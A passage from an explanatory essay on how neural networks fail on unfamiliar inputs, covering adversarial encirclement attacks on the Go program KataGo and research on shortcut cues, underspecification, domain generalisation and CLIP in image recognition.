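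The search formula helps explain why so much calculation achieves so little. If the network rates the ring as safe in every position the search reaches, every line of play gets the same wrong evaluation. The error disappears only when the search reaches the capture, which may be too late to save the ring.

These win rates do not measure how often KataGo misjudges unusual positions in general, because the adversary targets positions that KataGo handles badly. The adversary is not a strong player otherwise, and Wang and colleagues found that even human amateurs can beat it.

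### How people repeated the attack

People can understand the weakness well enough to exploit it without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who co-wrote the paper, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat almost any opponent.

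For comparison, in July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, became the first person to beat KataGo in an official game, but he needed a two-stone advantage (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*).

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a guide to the method, advises players to start filling the ring's liberties even when a normal count suggests they will lose the race. The program often plays elsewhere instead of defending, making the slightly slack moves typical of a program that is far ahead.

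Other Go programs have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues' adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It won so few because it still chose its moves by predicting KataGo's replies. People using the same method could adapt to their opponents, and they beat both programs as well as two others, FineArt and Sai.

### Why self-play did not expose the weakness

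KataGo's developer, David Wu, thinks its network learned a way of counting liberties that works when a group branches like a tree but fails when the stones form a loop. The network may pass a running count of liberties from one part of the group to the next. This would count each liberty once in a branching group, but in a loop the same count could travel all the way round and be added again, making the group look safer than it is.

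In the discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, Wu defended this theory by pointing out that KataGo solves similar problems when there is no large loop and consistently fails when there is one. Wang and colleagues also compared two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the loop was complete in one and broken in the other. From layer 26 onwards, a few parts of the network responded very differently to the two positions, and later training against the attack changed the same parts. These findings support the idea that the loop itself matters, but they don't show that the network miscounts liberties.

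Self-play did little to correct the mistake because these rings rarely appear in ordinary games. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu explains that ring fights vary in many ways, including the size of the ring, the state of the group inside it, and the number of liberties on each side. KataGo learns normal fights from a huge number of examples, but too little of that knowledge carries over to rings.

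Self-play may also keep the program from correcting this mistake. If both players rate a ring as safe, neither has much reason to attack it, so the ring survives and the result of the game appears to confirm the estimate. A stronger player of the same kind could repeat the mistake for millions of games. Training similarly failed to correct the CoinRun agent's habit of running right.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

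In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from positions in which an encirclement was already under way, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. This training worked well against the original adversary, but researchers kept finding new versions of the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested the later networks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

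| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before retraining | Original | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| May 2023 | Original | 32 | 0% (50 games) |
| May 2023 | Original, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | New version | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Same new version | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Another new version | 65,536 | 56% |

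The last rows show that a network can learn to defend against one form of encirclement without learning to defend against others. To a person, these attacks differ little and are about equally easy to defend against. The rows don't mean that KataGo got worse, because the adversaries also changed and had more training.

Tseng and colleagues also had KataGo and the adversary take turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final KataGo network beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A new adversary, trained separately with less than 5% of the computing power used for the KataGo network, won 81% at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so extra search was a good defence against that attack.

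Extra search also helps with a different weakness, the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating an earlier position. The attack beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits. Wu found that the network's output in these positions was the same under every version of the repetition rule, although the rule is part of its input. The version almost never matters in normal games, so training did little to teach the network to use it. The mistake involves only two or three moves, so search can find it more easily than the capture of a large ring.

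Another possible cause was the convolutional design of KataGo's network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) argues that large rings require an understanding of the whole board. Transformers can compare distant points directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer-based Go program only on its own self-play games. The program reached roughly the level of top human players, but lost 78% of games to an encircling adversary even at 65,536 visits. This largely rules out convolution as the sole cause, although a larger transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining explanation.

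They suggest training against a much wider range of attacks, or using methods that keep many different opponents in training. The computation required is a major obstacle. In their nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defence.

The May 2024 network's 56% loss rate is the newest measured result here, and KataGo has changed a great deal since then. In the summer of 2026 it moved to transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis based on KataGo, describes them as significantly stronger, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. But better play in normal games would not show that the new networks can handle rings. Testing that would require training a new adversary against them, since the old adversaries could fail even if the weakness remains.

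## What research on image recognition has found about unfamiliar data

Training can lead a network to use the wrong cue even when a better one is available. Suppose a recogniser only has to tell kings from queens, which appear equally often. The shape of the piece gives the right answer in 95% of the training photographs. In the other 5%, other pieces hide the top of the crown. The kings also happen to have a red rim around the base and the queens a green one, so colour gives the right answer in every photograph.

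A rule that uses shape makes mistakes on 5% of the training photographs, while a rule that uses colour makes none. Training minimises average error, so it selects the colour rule. Combining the two cues can't improve on zero errors, and the colour rule also makes no mistakes on held-out photographs of the same pieces.

Now suppose that in a new chess set, either piece is equally likely to have a red or a green rim. The colour rule is right 50% of the time, the same as guessing, while the shape rule would still have been right 95% of the time. A real network may use a mixture of the two. If it follows colour in a share q of the cases where the cues disagree, then

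accuracy = 0.475 + 0.025q + 0.475(1 − q) = 0.95 − 0.45q

The first term covers the pieces where both cues are right (0.95 × 0.5). The other two terms cover the half of the pieces where the cues disagree.

Including enough varied examples in the training data can make a model rely on shape instead of colour. If a share m of the training photographs had randomly coloured rims, colour would be wrong on m/2 of all the training photographs and shape would still be wrong on 5%, so shape would become the better cue only once m passed 10%. A much smaller share made a clear difference in CoinRun, where neither cue started at a disadvantage.

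### Texture and shape in ordinary photographs

Ordinary photographs may contain a cue like the coloured rim. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks recognise objects by their outline or by their surface. The networks had trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. The researchers used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant.

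When people gave an answer that matched either the shape or the texture in an image, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time. For four convolutional networks, the figure was 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16).

Texture is also nearly enough to do well on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could examine only patches of 9×9 pixels, too small to contain the outline of most objects. The right category was among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. They then repainted every photograph in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. Even after training on these images, the network had the right category in its top five for only 10.0% of them.

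An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose the shape 81% of the time, up from 22%. It also performed better on every image distortion tested except blur, although none of the distortions had appeared in its training. The network's design was unchanged, so the preference for texture must have come largely from the training images.

Later work disputes that the preference was for texture at all. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the repainting covered the background as well as the object, which gave texture an advantage. People in the original study also answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained, as a share of accuracy on the original images:

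| Tested on the altered images | Cut into 9 tiles and shuffled | Cut into 36 tiles and shuffled | Texture smoothed away | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Shuffling 36 small tiles of an image keeps the texture but breaks up local shapes such as an eye or a wheel. ResNet-50 with basic training lost almost three-quarters of its accuracy on these shuffled images, whereas a network that mainly used texture should have kept most of it. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mostly on local shape.

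However, the two experiments measure different things. A network that used the coloured rim first and the shape of the crown as a backup would follow colour whenever the two conflicted, but might lose little accuracy if the rims turned grey. Shuffled tiles are also unfamiliar images, with hard edges that photographs don't contain, so part of the drop may be unrelated to shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that modern training often includes alterations similar to the shuffling, which could raise the scores of networks trained that way.

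Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, also found that people often disagreed about which texture an original image contained, and that the usual score doesn't show how much a network recognises. A network that identifies 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that masking the texture in the background raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted images did.

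The claim that convolutional networks inherently prefer texture has therefore not held up well. There is much stronger evidence that training shapes which cues they use. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on several kinds of image, and it depended most on colour for medical images and most on texture for aerial ones. We would expect this from the example of the king and queen, since each kind of image has its own most reliable cues.

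*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) cites evidence that vision-language models favour shape more than their own image encoders do, and that the wording of a prompt can change how much they favour it. Asking a model to judge chess pieces by shape might therefore help a little, but only if the encoder passes on the details that distinguish the pieces.

### Equal scores on the usual test

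In the example of the king and queen, colour was a more accurate cue than shape in training, but only because other pieces sometimes hid the crowns. Otherwise, both cues would have been 100% accurate. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this kind of problem underspecification, meaning that the training data and the usual test don't determine which of several very different networks a developer ends up with.

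On the set with random rims, a network that follows colour in a share q of disagreements scores 1 − q/2, which is between 50% and 100%. q may depend on chance factors such as the network's random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Developers control these with a random seed, so two runs of the same program with different seeds can produce networks that look equally good but behave differently on a new chess set.

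*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) examines how variation between runs of the same method affects comparisons of methods in medical imaging. If two runs of one method can differ significantly, a significant difference between single runs of two methods is weak evidence that either method is better. The paper uses simulations to estimate how much larger the difference has to be to account for this variation.

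Training many networks and keeping the one that scores best is not a reliable solution. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares networks that differ only in their random seeds, measuring how well each one provably resists tiny changes to an image. For handwritten digits, the seeds that did well on one test set also did well on a second, with a correlation of at least 96.6%. For images of frost on Mars, the correlation was as low as 31.1%.

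Choosing between networks requires pictures for which the candidate cues lead to different answers. One way to get them is to split the photographs by chess set, as the fast.ai respondent recommended.

### A bound on the error in a new setting

Theory offers a guarantee of sorts. In *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a limit on how badly a classifier trained in one setting, the source, can do in another, the target. For a task with two possible answers, it is

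ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + D + λ

- ε_T(h) is the error rate of the classifier h in the target setting.
- ε_S(h) is its error rate in the source setting.
- D measures how different the two settings look to the kind of classifier in use. Take any two classifiers of that kind and compare how often they disagree in the source with how often they disagree in the target. D is the largest difference that any pair can produce. (Papers usually write it as ½d_HΔH.)
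- λ is the lowest total that any single classifier of that kind can achieve when its error rates in the two settings are added together. If λ is large, no classifier of that kind does well in both.

In the king and queen example, suppose the only available classifiers are the shape rule and the colour rule. They disagree on 5% of the training photographs and 50% of the new ones, so D = 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45. The shape rule is wrong 5% of the time in both settings, so λ = 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. The colour rule makes no errors on the training photographs, so the bound on its error on the new ones is 0 + 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55. Its actual error there is 0.50.

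For the shape rule, the bound is 0.05 + 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.60, although the rule's actual error is only 0.05. The bound therefore ranks the two rules in the wrong order. Only the first term, the ordinary training error, depends on which classifier the developer picks, and it was already lower for the colour rule.

The bound seldom gives a useful number for real networks. A large network is so flexible that some pair of weight settings will give the same answers on nearly every photograph of the old chess set and different answers on nearly every photograph of the new one. D is then close to 1, so the bound only limits the error rate to at most about 100%. Calculating λ also requires labelled photographs of the new set, and a developer who has those can measure the error directly.

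*Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a related bound with separate terms for a change in the inputs (as with a new chess set) and a change in the right answers (as with swapped piece codes). This bound has the same practical weakness. If the old and new pictures don't overlap at all, the input term alone is 2, even though the worst possible error is 1.

The terms still help explain why a repair might work or fail. DANN, the adversarial method from the study of chessboard photographs, is in effect an attempt to reduce D. But if it matches the kings of one set with the queens of another, no classifier that uses those features can do well on both sets, so λ goes up.

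### Special algorithms compared with plain training

Researchers have proposed many training methods for this problem. In domain generalisation, they train a network on several "domains", such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and then test it on a new one, such as sketches. The training data includes no pictures from the new domain, not even unlabelled ones.

By 2020 there were dozens of methods for handling unfamiliar data, but their inventors had tested them under different conditions. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built a common test called DomainBed, with nine algorithms and seven datasets. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each algorithm and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

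One of the nine was plain training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools all the pictures and minimises the average error. With a fairly large network and ordinary data augmentation, it beat the best published result on all four datasets that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared with earlier work. On PACS, which consists of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it scored 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the previous best.

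*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) list results by algorithm for PACS and for the larger DomainNet:

| Method | What it adds to plain training | PACS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Nothing | 85.5% | 40.9% |
| CORAL | Matches how features vary together in each domain | 86.2% | 41.5% |
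| Mixup | Blends pairs of training images | 84.6% | 39.2% |
| DANN | Hides the domain from a discriminator | 83.7% | 38.3% |
| IRM | Seeks features for which one classifier is best in every domain | 83.5% | 33.9% |

IRM's poor results are the most surprising, because it directly addresses the problem of the coloured rims. If the rims meant different things in different training sets, no single way of using them would be best in every set, so a model trained with IRM should learn to ignore them. The method evidently doesn't work that well on real images.

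These results are compatible with the success of CORAL and DANN on chessboard photographs, where both methods had unlabelled pictures from the new setting and Jabbour and colleagues used labelled ones to tune them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider such tuning invalid in a test of domain generalisation, because nobody has those labels for a truly new setting. They argue that an algorithm is incomplete until its inventors specify how to tune it without them.

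Published gains still shrink when other researchers repeat the experiments. TerraIncognita contains photographs from wildlife cameras, with each camera location treated as a domain. A method called IB-ERM had a reported average of 56.4% on this dataset, about ten points above the 46.1% DomainBed reported for plain training. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports new runs of both methods, in which IB-ERM scored 50.3% and plain training 49.0%.

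In the largest recent comparison, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on data that combine video, sound and other signals. They compared plain training with eight methods designed to help networks handle unfamiliar data. In one test, networks learned to recognise actions from clips of people and animals and were then tested on cartoons. With video and sound as input, networks given plain training scored 53.4%, and those trained with the best of the eight methods scored 55.8%. A network trained on the cartoons themselves scored 88.5%.

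Dong and colleagues call the gains from special methods marginal, which is fair for the cartoons but less so elsewhere. The best method for each task beat plain training by about five points on kitchen videos and eight on detecting motor faults. However, MBCD, which did best on the kitchen videos, came last on the motor faults, below plain training, so a developer with a new problem would not have known which method to choose.

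### Varied training data and CLIP

Changing the training data brought a bigger improvement. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images. Training makes the two encoders' outputs more similar for an image and its own caption, and more different for mismatched pairs. To classify a picture without further training, a program compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest.

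CLIP recognised sketches, paintings and other unusual images far better than networks trained on ImageNet did. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested possible reasons one by one. It found that changing which images the network trained on made a substantial difference, while the number of images, the use of captions and the training formula explained little or nothing.

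Models of this kind get nearly perfect scores on some of the older tests. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports an average of 98.59% on PACS for one pretrained model, compared with 85.5% for plain training in the table above. The paper's proposed method also made less difference on larger models.

A score like that may not mean that the model can handle unfamiliar pictures. The web is full of cartoons and sketches, so the model may have seen pictures like those in PACS during training. The same doubt applies to DINOv2, the network behind ChessQueries.

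### Removing the familiar images

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested CLIP after retraining it without the training images that most resembled the test images. Its performance hardly fell, which seemed to show that CLIP was not just recognising near-copies of images it had trained on.

Many of the same researchers then found that the experiment had removed only the sketches that looked like the test sketches, leaving many others in the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimated that at least 6.4% of the remaining 187 million images were "renditions", such as drawings, paintings and graphics. A network could have learned to recognise sketches from these without training on a near-copy of a test image.

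They therefore removed the whole style. After labelling 19,000 web images by hand, they trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, and used it to collect 57 million images that were almost all photographs. They trained CLIP on these and on two other collections of the same size, then tested it on cleaned sets of photographs and renditions:

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
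|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When CLIP was trained without renditions, it lost more than half its accuracy on them, while its accuracy on photographs was slightly higher than when it was trained on the random sample. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training only makes models appear to generalise to new styles. They found about the same relative loss with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so adding more photographs seems unlikely to reduce the loss.

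This is strong evidence that CLIP's ability with sketches depends largely on having trained on renditions. It leaves open whether experience of several styles helps with one that is completely new. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested that by training smaller CLIP models on controlled mixtures of styles. All of the models below faced the same test sketches:

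| Training images | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and four other styles, no sketches added | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of some other objects in the test's list of answers | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of objects outside that list instead | 36.9% |
| All styles, including sketches of the tested objects | 44.3% |

Adding clip art, paintings and two other styles to the training data closed about 43% of the gap between the first row and the last. Training on varied styles therefore helps with a new style, but less than training on that style itself.

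The third row shows that a little training on the new style can make recognition worse. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learned the shortcut of labelling any sketch as one of the objects sketched in its training data. A chess recogniser could make the same mistake if the only cartoon pieces in its training data were kings and queens. Photographs of the starting position avoid this because they include every kind of piece.

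Training on varied styles also failed for one style, very rough doodles. A model trained on doodles of some objects recognised 50.7% of new doodles of those objects but only 1.7% of doodles of other objects, even though it had trained on those other objects in several other styles. The network's processing of doodles overlapped less with its processing of the other styles. It is hard to predict whether such a model would process pieces carved as cartoon characters more like sketches or more like doodles.

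### Tests that are still unfamiliar

If the training data of web-trained models already includes most styles, a fair test requires pictures that are rare even on the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) invented six distortions for this purpose in *LAION-C*. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of tiny unrelated pictures, and another covers it with stickers. They tested 58 models and 19 people on sorting the distorted photographs into 16 categories.

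On three of the distortions, including the stickers, the best model clearly beat the best person. On the other three, they were about equal, though people did better than every model on the strongest version of one. A few years earlier, people had been far ahead on tests of this kind. These results are the best evidence against the view that web-trained models only do well on the kinds of images they were trained on.

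The result somewhat overstates the models' performance, because the best of 58 is more likely to be exceptional than the best of 19. The distorted images were also made from ordinary photographs of ordinary objects. They test whether a model can still recognise a familiar object, such as a dog, when the image is distorted in an unfamiliar way, which is a different problem from recognising a chess bishop carved in a new shape.

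Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, measured familiarity for each picture separately. They started with a publicly available version of CLIP and compared its output v for a picture with its output t for the correct label:

alignment = (v · t) / (|v| |t|)

A high value means that the original training had already taught the model to connect this picture with the right word. They calculated it before any fine-tuning, then split five of DomainBed's datasets into well-learned and poorly learned pictures. The table gives average accuracy on each part:

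| Model | Well-learned pictures | Poorly learned pictures | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with no fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% | 71.5% |
| Plain fine-tuning on the other domains | 71.1% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
| CLIPood, the best single method | 84.7% | 57.1% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning that included the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% | 86.8% |

Plain fine-tuning made CLIP worse because the model learned about the training domains but lost more general knowledge. The same could happen to anyone who fine-tunes a large model on one or two chess sets. CLIPood limits this loss partly by averaging the original weights with the fine-tuned ones. It beat plain fine-tuning by 10 points on the poorly learned pictures. This result qualifies the lesson from DomainBed, because it shows that special methods can help considerably when the starting network has already learned a great deal and the method preserves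 that learning.

CLIPood's accuracy was 27.6 points lower on the poorly learned pictures. Some of that drop is because those pictures are harder for any model, as even the model trained on the test domain lost 15.2 points. The rest suggests that fine-tuning on other domains does little to make up for what the original training missed. Teterwak and colleagues found that having a similar-looking image in the original training data predicted success much less well than alignment did, since a picture can resemble something in that data that the model never learned to name.

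More recent studies also try to measure unfamiliarity instead of assuming it. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) evaluates CLIP on 33 datasets that range from familiar to very unusual, and argues that the unusual ones need different fine-tuning methods. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tests CLIP only on combinations of concepts that never occurred together in its training data. It finds that how often the concepts appeared in that data helps predict how well CLIP handles the new combinations.

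A developer could measure alignment for a new chess set before training anything, using just two photographs of the starting position. A low score for the bishops, for example, would suggest that the model had not learned to recognise bishops of that design. Calculating the score requires a model with a text encoder, so it would work for CLIP but not directly for ChessQueries.
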